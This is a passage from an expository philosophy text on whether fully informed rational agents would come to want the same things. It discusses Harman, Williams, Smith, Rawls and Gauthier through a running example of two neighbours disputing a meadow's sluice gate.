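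If she is right, Ben owes Ana more than Gewirth's rights would give her. Following Kant, Korsgaard rules out treating people in ways they could not possibly consent to, such as deceiving or coercing them. It would be wrong for Ben to frighten Ana with a lie about fever. It would probably also be wrong for him to threaten to sell his half to a quarry, though Korsgaard acknowledges that coercion is notoriously hard to distinguish from offering an incentive. Ben would also have some reason to help Ana, since she lives next door and Korsgaard thinks we have a reason to help someone nearby who needs immediate help to carry out an ambition.

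Korsgaard describes several ways to share another person's end. One can promote it because it is theirs, trust that there is something interesting in it, see what that is, or adopt it as one's own. Ben might come to see what Ana finds interesting in marsh birds without adopting her end as his own, and she might do the same with his cattle. Each of them would then have a reason to open the gate and a reason to keep it shut. Korsgaard doesn't think they can settle this by adding up what each would gain, because the total would not be good for anyone. They would have to find a decision they could both accept, and her argument doesn't determine whether that decision would leave the meadow wet or dry.

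## Whether fully informed rational agents would come to want the same things, from 1975

Ana and Ben would not need a decision they could both accept if enough information and careful thought led them to want the same thing for the meadow. In the 1970s Gilbert Harman and Bernard Williams each gave an account of reasons that allows people to go on wanting different things however well they reason. Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, replied in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that if this were so, nobody would have a reason to do anything, but he thought that people who reasoned well enough would come to want the same things.

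### Harman on people whom moral reasons don't reach

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman describes a contented employee of Murder, Inc., who was raised to respect members of the "family" and despise everyone else. His present job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. He would laugh at anyone who told him not to, and we would have given him no reason to stop unless we could point to some practical difficulty, such as the chance that the police will catch him. Harman's other examples include visitors from outer space who care nothing for human life, and cannibals who eat the only survivor of a shipwreck.

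Harman accepts that we can condemn such people, for instance by calling the killer a criminal or saying that it is terrible that such murders happen. But he thinks we misuse language if we say that the killer *ought not* to kill Ortcutt, or that it is wrong *of him*, because this implies that he has a reason to refrain. Harman assumes that a person's reasons come from their goals, desires and intentions, and the killer has none that would give him such a reason. Harman also finds "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" oddly weak. He thinks this is because Hitler was beyond the reach of moral considerations, not because the crime was so large. By contrast, an admirer who imagines Stalin choosing mass murder with anguish, as the lesser disaster, can naturally say that Stalin ought not to have done it.

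This evidence from language is shaky, because many people find nothing odd in saying that the killer ought not to kill. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman reports asking students about Martians who have no reason at all to refrain from harming humans. Some students say it would not be wrong for the Martians to harm us. Others say it would. When he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain, they answer that they took him to mean no self-interested reason, since the Martians could not lack a moral one. Harman fairly concludes that these students aren't relativists, but that leaves open whether they are mistaken.

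He gave a more explicit argument in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978). It defends the view that a moral demand can apply to one person and not to another, though some moral demands apply to both, without any more basic moral demand on both of them to explain the difference. Driving on the left in England and on the right in France is not an example, because one demand, to follow the local rule, explains both. The argument runs roughly as follows:

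1. A moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it, or if they fail to accept it only because of ignorance of non-moral facts, a failure to reason something through, or a non-moral mental defect such as confusion.
2. Some people don't accept a demand that applies to others, and this is not due to ignorance, bad reasoning or any such defect. Nor would either group, if free of these faults, accept a more basic demand that explained the difference.
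3. So different moral demands can apply to different people "all the way down".

For the second step, Harman cites professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain. He also cites Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi, who seemed to accept a weaker demand against making animals suffer than middle-class Americans did.

Harman argues that a demand may apply to Ana and not to the killer just because it is rational for Ana to accept it and not rational for the killer. This is his reply to the objection that a more basic demand on both must explain the difference. On his account, the only demand on both would be to be rational, which isn't a moral demand.

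Harman doesn't think the killer reasons badly, because he sees practical reasoning as a way of revising the beliefs, desires and intentions one already has. People change these as little as they can while making them more coherent and satisfying their basic needs. The killer starts from different attitudes, so he can reason well and still reach different conclusions. Harman accepts that coherence discourages arbitrary distinctions. It seems arbitrary to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals, and he thinks this explains why people have some concern for animals. The killer's distinction between the family and everyone else looks just as arbitrary. But Harman adds that coherence competes with inertia and with people's other desires, which is why concern for animals is so weak.

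The first step has attracted more criticism. In 1958 William Frankena objected to arguments of this type on the ground that "reason" is ambiguous. There may be good reasons to *think* that the killer ought to stop even though he has no *motive* to stop. Tilley (2004), in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, replies that people also speak of a reason *for* someone to do something, which is a third sense, and that one can state the whole argument using it. That seems to answer the charge of ambiguity, but one could still follow Foot and say that the killer acts wrongly although he has no reason to stop.

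If Harman is right, Ana and Ben may not contradict each other even when they argue about right and wrong. "Draining marshes is wrong" would be true in relation to the demands Ana accepts and false in relation to those Ben accepts. Harman grants that they *mean* to disagree, because each assumes that the other accepts the same demands. Once they learn otherwise, they have to stop stating their dispute in those terms. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) also doubts that very different communities contradict each other, since they may not share moral concepts, but uses this point to defend moral truths that are not relative to anyone. Neither view implies anything about whether such people would come to want the same things.

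### Williams on where deliberation can lead

Williams thought reasoning could change a person's motivations more than Harman allowed. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he calls everything that can motivate a person their motivational set. It includes desires, loyalties, projects, habits of emotional reaction and dispositions to value things, none of which need be selfish. He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation starting from this set could motivate them to do it.

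Deliberation corrects mistakes of fact. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has none. Deliberation also includes finding the cheapest or most pleasant way to satisfy a desire, arranging to satisfy several desires one after another, and deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more. It can make a vague end specific, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening works out what would be entertaining. And a person who vividly imagines an outcome may lose the desire for it or acquire a new one.

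So Ben's aims could change a good deal, but how they change depends on what he cared about at the start. If he wants a satisfying life in the country and has assumed that he needs cattle to have one, he might spend a week in a marsh and decide that he needs birds instead. If he loves cattle for their own sake, the same week may only make him miss them.

Williams tests the idea on Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family still insist that there is a reason for him to do so. Williams calls this a claim about an *external* reason, one that is supposed to hold whatever the person's motives are. He argues against such claims as follows:

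1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason.
2. He could do this only if he came to believe that it was a reason and so acquired a new motivation.
3. His family's moving speeches might produce this change, but that would not show that they were right. He would have to arrive at the new motivation by deliberating correctly.
4. Deliberation has to start from motivations he already has. If it could lead from them to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from.

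Williams concludes that the family are bluffing if they suggest that Owen is irrational. He thinks it can make sense to call people who fail to care about others cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, but he doesn't think an egoist's fault is usually irrationality.

The fourth step assumes that whether a person deliberates correctly depends only on what they already care about. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* objects that sound deliberation already involves requirements that don't come from present desires. The man with the petrol, for instance, ought to correct his belief whether or not he cares about truth. Tilley (1997) makes a related point in *Motivation and Practical Reasons*, where Jane wants jam and knows that she can get it at the market, but is completely unmoved. She still has a reason to go and is at fault for being unmoved, because reasons need only be able to move people *in so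 far as they are rational*. A follower of Kant could then say that the killer has a reason to spare Ortcutt and is as much at fault as Jane.

Williams thinks it is up to the Kantian to show what the killer's mistake is. This seems fair, because we can say exactly what is wrong with Jane: she doesn't take an easy means to something she wants. We cannot yet say anything so definite about the killer.

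Williams doesn't predict that people will always differ. He sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion", and he leaves it unclear how far someone could get. But on his view, Ana may eventually have to stop telling Ben that he has a reason to open the gate. *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) presents Williams's account of reasons as the philosophical basis of his liberalism, and connects it with his later interest in imaginatively entering other people's outlooks without endorsing them. Ana might understand Ben's farming this way and find nothing in it that would lead him to want a wetland. She could still oppose him, but she should not pretend that reason supports her position.

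### Smith on what every rational person would want

Smith accepted most of Williams's account of deliberation but not his conclusion. He argued that what people have reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. The fully rational self acts as an adviser, and its advice may differ from what it would do itself. For example, a perfectly calm Ana might talk to Ben but want the actual, furious Ana to go home.

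Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out what Smith requires of a fully rational person:

- They have no false beliefs.
- They have all the relevant true beliefs.
- They deliberate correctly, which includes using their imagination and making vague ends specific, as Williams described.
- They are free of depression, apathy and similar conditions.
- They want their desires as a whole to be coherent and justified.

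None of these conditions requires them to want anything in particular outside their own reasoning. Smith still claimed that all fully rational people would converge in their desires, and that there would be no reasons at all if they didn't.

Smith's first argument starts from how people argue about reasons. When Ana says there is a reason to open the gate and Ben denies it, they seem to be talking about the same thing. If reasons were relative to each person's desires, Smith says, she would be talking about reasons-for-Ana and he about reasons-for-Ben. His second argument is that without convergence, a person's reasons would depend on which desires they happened to start with. This would be arbitrary, and arbitrariness tends to undermine a consideration's status as a reason.

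Sobel replies that people can argue about a particular person's reasons even if reasons are relative. Ana and Ben may disagree about what Ben has reason to do. On Williams's view, they are disagreeing about what Ben would want if he deliberated well, and there is a fact about that, just as there is a fact about how red wine affects the body. In reply to the charge of arbitrariness, Sobel says that he likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and he sees nothing confused about treating this as a reason to choose chocolate even though other people prefer vanilla. If Smith were right, a single failure to converge would leave us without even a reason to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and I think most readers will agree.

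Smith could give up the claim that all reasons depend on convergence and still maintain that fully rational people would converge. Convergence, as he understands it, allows for differences in taste. He prefers beer to wine and doesn't expect rational people to agree about that. He treats such preferences as part of a person's circumstances, so everyone might agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar and that someone who prefers beer doesn't.

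Agreement of this sort wouldn't end many conflicts. According to Sobel, Smith counts two people as converging if their desires have the same content when described from each one's own point of view. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have therefore converged, and so have Francis and Charles. If Ana's love of marshes and Ben's love of cattle are tastes, Ana and Ben could converge and still fight over the wheel, as they did when both were egoists.

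Sobel borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, so this preference is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is what he calls an ideal, because he wants himself not to be cruel even if he should come to enjoy it. If protecting wetlands is an ideal for Ana, she wants to go on protecting them even if she stops loving birds. Full convergence would then require rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to have the same ideals. These include personal ideals, such as always dressing fashionably, which people often hold without thinking that reason requires them. It is hard to see what fact or inference would lead everyone to the same ideals.

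### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard gave the most troublesome case in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. He imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the facts, plans well and has no conflicting aims. Unlike Harman's killer, who may never have thought about what Ortcutt's death would be like for Ortcutt, Caligula has imagined his victims' pain in detail, and this makes him more eager to inflict it.

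Decision theory doesn't count against him, since his preferences could be the exact reverse of a perfectly benevolent person's and would then be just as coherent. If he is possible, fully rational people don't all come to want the same things. Sharon Street later defended the possibility of coherent agents with even stranger aims.

On Smith's 1994 theory, either Caligula has made a mistake or nobody has any reasons. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith discusses a similar figure, a successful criminal who believes he has reason to get rich whatever the harm to others. Smith calls this criminal intellectually arrogant because he holds to his opinion against almost everyone else's and can't explain why his should count for more. That may be true of many criminals, but Caligula can admit that everyone else wants something different and go on wanting what he wants without claiming any special insight.

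Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that the charge doesn't work. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's arguments and revise their own views until everything fits together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, with desires to match, and Shcanlon ends up believing in duties that utilitarians reject. We would have to know whose starting points were credible to say which of them has reasoned ideally. Smith had hoped to explain this by saying that bad reasoners are guilty of arrogance or group-think, but he now admits he couldn't say what these are without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share. He calls his 1994 attempt to vindicate morality a failure.

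In *The relativity of reasons* (2001), Richard Joyce had argued more generally that anyone who thinks immorality is always irrational faces a dilemma. If reasons don't depend on what a person cares about, people may be alienated from their own reasons, as Owen would be from his family's. If they do, the result is relativism. Convergence was supposed to avoid both problems, since reasons would depend on what people would want and still be the same for everyone.

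### Shared desires from the idea of an ideal agent

Smith had already begun to look for a different argument. Like Korsgaard, he now starts from the idea that agents, like houses, come with a standard of their own, though he draws on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson for it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is something with the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy its desires in it.
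2. An ideal agent has these capacities to the fullest extent and exercises them robustly, so that its success doesn't depend on luck.
3. The two capacities can conflict. Someone who wants to believe something comforting, whatever the evidence, can satisfy this desire only by knowing less. To avoid this, an ideal agent must want not to interfere with its own exercise of its capacities.
4. Exercising them takes time and depends on what other agents do. So an ideal agent must want not to interfere with *any* agent's exercise of these capacities, and must want to help make sure that agents have such capacities to exercise.
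5. What people have reason to do is what their ideal selves would want them to do. So everyone has reason not to interfere and reason to help.

Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, presents the result as two moral principles that people must weigh against each other, one resembling a duty and the other the aim of producing good outcomes.

This would give Smith a better answer to Caligula. Caligula may be perfectly coherent, but he isn't an ideal agent, because he lacks desires that every ideal agent has. His ideal self would want him to leave other people alone, at least if the desires that all ideal agents share outweigh the desire to cause suffering.

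The fourth step looks like the weakest. Caligula needs other people not to interfere with him, but it doesn't follow that he must want not to interfere with them, especially if he has a strong guard. Gewirth's argument had the same gap. Smith could reply that an ideal agent's success has to be robust, and that a tyrant's depends on the luck of staying in power. But Caligula's position would be more secure if others wanted not to interfere with him, and his own good will towards them helps only if it makes theirs more likely. To get further, Smith has to ask which desires would allow *all* agents to do well if they all had them, which is a different question from what makes one agent a good example of its kind.

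Michael Bukowski has objected that Smith's premises about ideal agents are indefensible and that the desires of such agents would not give anyone else reasons. The second objection resembles Enoch's objection to Korsgaard, since Caligula can ask why he should care what an ideal agent would want. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* argues that Smith can answer both of Bukowski's objections.

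Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it gives Ana and Ben only two desires in common. Like Gewirth's rights, these desires would limit what they may do to each other, but their ideal selves could still have different final desires, one for a wetland and the other for pasture.

### What would count as evidence

Smith's original claim was about every *possible* rational agent, not just human beings. He says that if everyone alive wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, that might be an accident, because other possible people might want something else. So no amount of human agreement could establish the claim, though a single rational Caligula would refute it. Whether such a Caligula is possible depends on what counts as a mistake in reasoning, which observation alone can't settle.

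Evidence about actual people can still bear on how likely human beings are to converge. In 1994 Smith pointed out that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once seemed hopeless. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths. Sobel objects that much of this agreement came from bad arguments, from shared religion and upbringing, or from addressing people who were in no position to object. Smith would need a string of historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic, not force or guile. Sobel doesn't claim that there are no such cases, but Smith hadn't produced any.

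Disagreement is poor evidence too, since the people who disagree are seldom well informed. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe how it can also persist between people with exactly the same values. They model moral reasoning as a calculation that nobody has the time or memory to complete. People have to choose how many of those affected to consider separately and how far ahead to trace the consequences, and doing more of one leaves less capacity for the other.

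Suppose Ana and Ben both care only about the total welfare of the valley, and flooding the meadow would reduce that welfare by 5 this year and raise it by 1 in each later year. Ben looks three years beyond this one, finds a net loss of 2, and opposes the flood. Ana looks ten years beyond it, finds a net gain of 5, and supports the flood. (The model gives later years somewhat less weight, which I ignore here.) An observer might easily mistake their disagreement for a conflict of final ends. But the model assumes a single correct measure of value that reasoners with unlimited capacity would all use, so it can't show that people who begin with different values would come to share them.

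The deliberative polls described earlier come closer to testing this. On average, participants became slightly less likely to share a favourite option, which counts against the idea that a little information leads people to agree. But a weekend of discussion falls far short of making people fully rational, and the polls measured preferences about policies rather than final ends.

Better evidence of lasting divergence would come from people who agree on every fact either thinks relevant, can each explain what the other sees in their end, and still want opposite things. Harman thought Brandt had found something like this among the Hopi, but he admitted that psychological theories supported different conclusions. Someone who believes in convergence can always suppose that one more fact or effort of imagination would have changed somebody's mind. This is reasonable while they can suggest what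 the missing fact might be, but much less so otherwise.

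## Rational agreement between agents with different ends: Rawls and Gauthier, from 1971

Even if Ana and Ben never want the same thing for the meadow, they might agree on terms for living beside it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) asked which terms rational people would accept if they didn't know what their own ends were. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1932–2023) assumed that people do know their own ends, and argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is still rational for them to make and keep fair agreements. By then Rawls had given up the idea that rationality alone could lead people to fair terms.

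### Rawls's veil of ignorance

Rawls imagines people choosing the principles that will govern the main institutions of their society. A "veil of ignorance" hides from them how rich or talented they are and what they want from life. They know that they will have some ends, and that liberty, opportunity and income are useful for most ends, so each tries to secure a good share of these. Nobody can hold out for terms that suit their own case, because nobody knows what it is. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would allow inequalities of wealth only if the better positions were open to all and the worst-off benefited.

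The meadow is too small a matter for Rawls's principles, but it shows how the veil works. Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose a rule for the gate without knowing which of them is which. According to Rawls, people who know so little about themselves should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An open gate would leave one of them with 2 and a shut gate would leave one with 1, while a coin toss without guards is worth at least 4.5 to each. They would therefore agree to toss a coin. (Rawls himself would compare people's shares of things like income and liberty, not their utilities.)

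Each chooses for their own benefit, yet the result seems fair. In 1971 Rawls called the theory of justice "a part, perhaps the most significant part, of the theory of rational choice". According to *The reasonable and the rational* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, this claim soon met severe criticism and he eventually abandoned it. The sluice gate example shows the problem with the claim. The coin toss seems fair because the veil prevents Ben from exploiting advantages such as being stronger or already having his hands on the wheel. Rationality doesn't tell people to ignore such facts about themselves. Rawls added the veil because he thought that having a certain position in society is no reason to expect others to accept principles that favour it. That is a moral conviction, and he built it into the situation before anyone in it made a rational choice.

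### Why Rawls separated the reasonable from the rational

From 1980 Rawls distinguished the rational from the reasonable. People are rational in so far as they settle on ends, which may be unselfish, and pursue them intelligently. In the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) describes reasonable people as ready to offer others fair terms of cooperation and to keep to those terms if others do, even when they would gain by breaking them. Reasonable people also accept the "burdens of judgment", the causes of disagreement between people who are reasoning well, such as the difficulty of weighing different kinds of evidence and value. They therefore don't use political power to suppress reasonable doctrines that differ from their own.

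A dairy that is the only buyer in the valley might offer farmers a price that barely keeps them in business. The offer is rational if the farmers have to accept, but most people would call it unreasonable.

Rawls denied that one can derive the reasonable from the rational. The first mark of a reasonable person is keeping to fair terms even when doing so doesn't serve their ends, which a merely rational person would not do. Fair terms are also unlikely to emerge from rational bargaining between people who know their own strength, since the dairy has no need to offer more. Mandle (1999) notes in *The Reasonable in Justice as Fairness* that Rawls mentions Gauthier's attempt at a derivation and rejects it, but allows that nobody may be able to prove that such attempts must fail. Rawls adds that only philosophy, or a subject like economics, would make anyone think a derivation necessary, because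 people in these fields suppose that only the rational is intelligible.

This is a fair complaint against those who demand a justification for fairness but not for taking the means to one's ends. Korsgaard found that taking the means needs some explanation too. A drawback of Rawls's position is that if Ben is rational but unreasonable, Rawls can't show him that he has made a mistake by any standard Ben already accepts. When rulers or believers reject the politically reasonable altogether, Rawls says that their doctrines are politically unreasonable and that nothing more needs to be said within political liberalism. Foot had taken much the same view of the villain.

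*Finding Reasons for being Reasonable* (2015) raises the opposite objection, that Rawls's own arguments for distinguishing the reasonable from the rational make the reasonable seem derived from the rational. The objection has some force, because Rawls's fair terms are supposed to benefit everyone who keeps them. But they benefit people only compared with having no fair cooperation at all. A person who could secretly break the terms while others kept them would do better still, and rationality in Rawls's sense is not enough to stop that person.

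Suppose now that Ana and Ben are both reasonable. She believes that marshes are sacred, and he believes that God gave people the land to farm. Each may still think the other's doctrine false. Rawls hopes they will argue about public matters using political reasons both can accept, and abide by a vote if those reasons don't settle the question. He thinks conflicts of interest between classes or occupations need not arise so forcefully where people know their institutions are fair, but he says conflicts due to the burdens of judgment will always exist.

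### How people use the two words

Rawls thought people already understood the difference between being rational and being reasonable. The psychologists Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues tested this in *Folk standards of sound judgment* (2020). In one study, 239 people recruited online listed the first three characteristics that came to mind for someone who behaves rationally and for someone who behaves reasonably. They described both as calm and intelligent, but more often associated the rational person with logic and the suppression of emotion, and the reasonable person with honesty, kindness and fairness.

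The researchers also listed the hundred nouns that most often followed each adjective in over five billion words of online news. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis judged that 40 per cent of the nouns after "reasonable" concerned other people or changing circumstances, compared with 4 per cent of those after "rational".

Other participants predicted what each sort of person would do in games. When one player could share $10 with a stranger, they expected reasonable people to share more than rational people. The contrast was clearer in the prisoner's dilemma, where 303 of 387 participants (78 per cent) expected a reasonable person to cooperate and 190 (49 per cent) expected a rational person to. Participants didn't equate being reasonable with being kind, since they thought it reasonable, but not kind, for a player who had cooperated in the first round to stop in the second if the other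 player hadn't cooperated. Rawls's reasonable person is similar, keeping to fair terms if others do.

The words had a small effect on what people did themselves. In an experiment with 1,116 participants, those who had just recalled acting reasonably offered a stranger $4.28 out of $10 on average, and those who had recalled acting rationally offered $3.96. In Pakistan, Grossmann and colleagues found that street merchants and villagers who live mostly by barter expected reasonable people to share more than rational people would. Among bankers, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

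In a follow-up with 2,130 Western and 697 Chinese participants, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, found that people think of both the rational and the reasonable as ways of deliberating carefully, suggesting that "reasonable" doesn't just mean following one's heart.

These studies support Rawls's claim that people understand the reasonable without first deriving it from anything. They don't show that a derivation is impossible, since people could tell heat from motion long before physicists explained heat as motion. About half the participants also expected a rational person to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists say that a rational player won't, but Gauthier thought they were wrong.

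### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *The Incompleat Egoist* (2024), the online text of lectures from 1983, Gauthier says that Rawls uses principles of rational choice as tools for developing a theory of justice, while Gauthier develops moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice. When Rawls later disowned his 1971 claim, Gauthier wrote in *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation* that Rawls now understood his own theory better. Gauthier had already noted in *Morals by Agreement* that Rawls hadn't shown that principles of justice are principles of rational choice.

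His starting point is joint loss, which, as Gauthier observes, is common when people each try directly to maximise their own utility. They could agree to avoid it, but then each would face the question of Hobbes's Fool, who asks why he should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it. Gauthier answers by comparing two kinds of people:

- A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses whatever gives the most expected utility, given what others will do.
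- A *constrained maximizer* does their part in a joint plan that is fair and good for everyone, as long as they expect to do better this way than if everyone maximised separately. Otherwise they behave like a straightforward maximizer.

A straightforward maximizer may cooperate for years to protect a good reputation, but will cheat in what is certain to be the last round. Constrained maximizers cooperate even in that round if they expect the other player to, but they won't cooperate with someone they expect to cheat them.

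Gauthier proposes a bargaining rule called minimax relative concession to determine which joint plans are fair. Each person's potential gain is the most they could gain from an agreement that leaves no one worse off than they would be without one. Their concession is the share of this gain that they give up. Under this rule, a joint plan is fair if it makes the largest concession as small as possible.

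Ana and Ben can apply this to their guards. If both post guards, Ana can expect 3.5 and Ben 4.5. Without guards they have 10 to share, so either could gain at most 2 without leaving the other worse off than with guards. The largest concession is as small as possible when each gives up half of that possible gain and gets 1. Ana then has 4.5 and Ben 5.5, which is what an unguarded coin toss is worth to them.

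The result depends on what counts as having no agreement. Harman's *Rationality in Agreement* (1988) points out that Gauthier argues later in the book that people should measure their gains from a situation with no interaction at all. Gauthier didn't want anyone to improve their terms by first threatening the others. If no interaction means that the other person is absent, Ana would open the gate and get 8, and Ben would keep it shut and get 9. These add up to 17, but they have only 10 to share under an agreement, so measured from this point they have nothing to gain by bargaining.

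### When constraint pays

Gauthier has to show that constrained maximizers do better by their own standards than straightforward maximizers. This would be easy if everyone's disposition were visible, because constrained maximizers would then cooperate only with one another. Gauthier makes the weaker assumption that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but sometimes make mistakes.

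Suppose people meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation *u*₂, mutual defection *u*₁, and being exploited 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, the straightforward maximizer exploits the other with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect.

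| | Meets a constrained maximizer (chance *r*) | Meets a straightforward maximizer (chance 1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer gets | *u*₂ with chance *p*, otherwise *u*₁ | 0 with chance *q*, otherwise *u*₁ |
| Straightforward maximizer gets | 1 with chance *q*, otherwise *u*₁ | *u*₁ |

The condition under which constraint pays follows in four steps:

1. A constrained maximizer can expect *u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁. The second term is the gain from cooperating and the third is the loss from being exploited.
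2. A straightforward maximizer can expect *u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁).
3. So constraint pays if *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.
4. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/(*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)).

Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2/3, mutual defection is worth 1/3, and half the population are constrained maximizers. The first term on the right is then 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, constrained maximizers can expect about 0.42 and straightforward ones about 0.37. If *q* rises to 0.3, straightforward maximizers do better, with about 0.43 compared with 0.38 for constrained ones.

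The required ratio also depends on how many others are willing to cooperate. With the same payoffs, it must exceed 2.1 if nine people in ten are constrained maximizers, and 11 if only one in ten is. Mintoff accordingly says that Gauthier's defence of cooperation depends on others being cooperative enough and knowing enough about one another's dispositions. In a society made up almost entirely of cheats, Gauthier's argument gives nobody a reason to be the first to change.

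Ana and Ben have a harder problem than the people in this example. Each would gain only 1 from an agreement to do without guards, while a cheat who secretly posted a guard would gain another 2.5. If we rescale their payoffs to run from 0 to 1, and half the people in the valley are constrained maximizers, *p* has to be more than six times *q*.

### Whether people can read each other's dispositions

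The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people can tell cooperators from cheats in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers met in groups of three and talked for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each person decided in private whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. Players received $3 for exploiting the other player, $2 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. These payoffs are three times those in Gauthier's example.

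Participants cooperated in 146 of the 198 decisions, or 74 per cent. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time (130 of 161) when their partners had predicted cooperation, and defected 57 per cent of the time (21 of 37) when their partners had predicted defection, about twice the overall defection rate of 26 per cent. Participants were therefore translucent in Gauthier's sense, since their partners predicted their choices better than chance but not perfectly.

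The participants may not have been translucent enough for Gauthier's argument. We can roughly treat everyone who cooperated as a constrained maximizer and everyone who defected as a straightforward one, although some of the cooperators might have cooperated with anyone. Partners had predicted cooperation from 89 per cent of those who cooperated and 60 per cent of those who defected. The chance that two cooperators would recognise each other was therefore about 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79. The ratio of *p* to *q* is then about 0.79 to 0.60, or 1.3, but with 74 per cent cooperators Gauthier's condition requires about 2.4. On these figures a straightforward maximizer could expect $1.88 per game and a constrained one $1.43. Constraint would pay only if participants mistook no more than about a third of the defectors for cooperators.

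Later experiments have had mixed results. Joseph Manson, Matthew Gervais and Michelle Kline found in 2013 that strangers who chatted in threes, without knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, could not predict one another's choices better than chance. Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay ran three new studies in 2016 in which participants did know about the game, combined them with the earlier replications, and confirmed that people predict one another better than chance. The results may differ because people who know about the game can discuss it and make promises, which gives their partners more to judge them by.

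Neighbours like Ana and Ben, who have known each other for years, can probably recognise constraint in each other better than strangers can after half an hour. Gauthier's argument is therefore most convincing in small communities, where cheating is also most likely to damage a person's reputation. But that risk already gives a straightforward maximizer a reason to cooperate, so constraint adds least in these communities.

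### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Suppose the odds do favour constraint. Ben becomes a constrained maximizer, agrees with Ana to post no guards, and then finds that he could post one with no chance of being caught. Gauthier says it is rational for Ben to keep the agreement, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) denies that the benefit of having a disposition makes it rational to act on it.

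Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who cannot hide their dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, which is sensible because there is no point in threatening such a person. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up. Ignoring this threat would be fatal. It was rational to acquire the disposition, but it seems absurd to call acting on it rational when that means dying for a coconut.

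Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later revised his view so that people need not act on a disposition once they learn that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had already saved the person's life once, which made it worth acquiring on the whole. Even the revised view then implies that the person should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier could instead say that a disposition must be worth having at the moment one acts on it. This solves the coconut case but weakens his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits Ben while he is negotiating with Ana, but once she has sent her guard home, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to post his own.

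Another of Parfit's cases, based on an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, involves a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, and Gauthier's view implies that burning the manuscripts was rational too, even if the robber was already convinced that threats were useless and the fire did no good. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and he seems to be right. He allows that believing such acts rational may be useful, but points out that a useful belief can be false.

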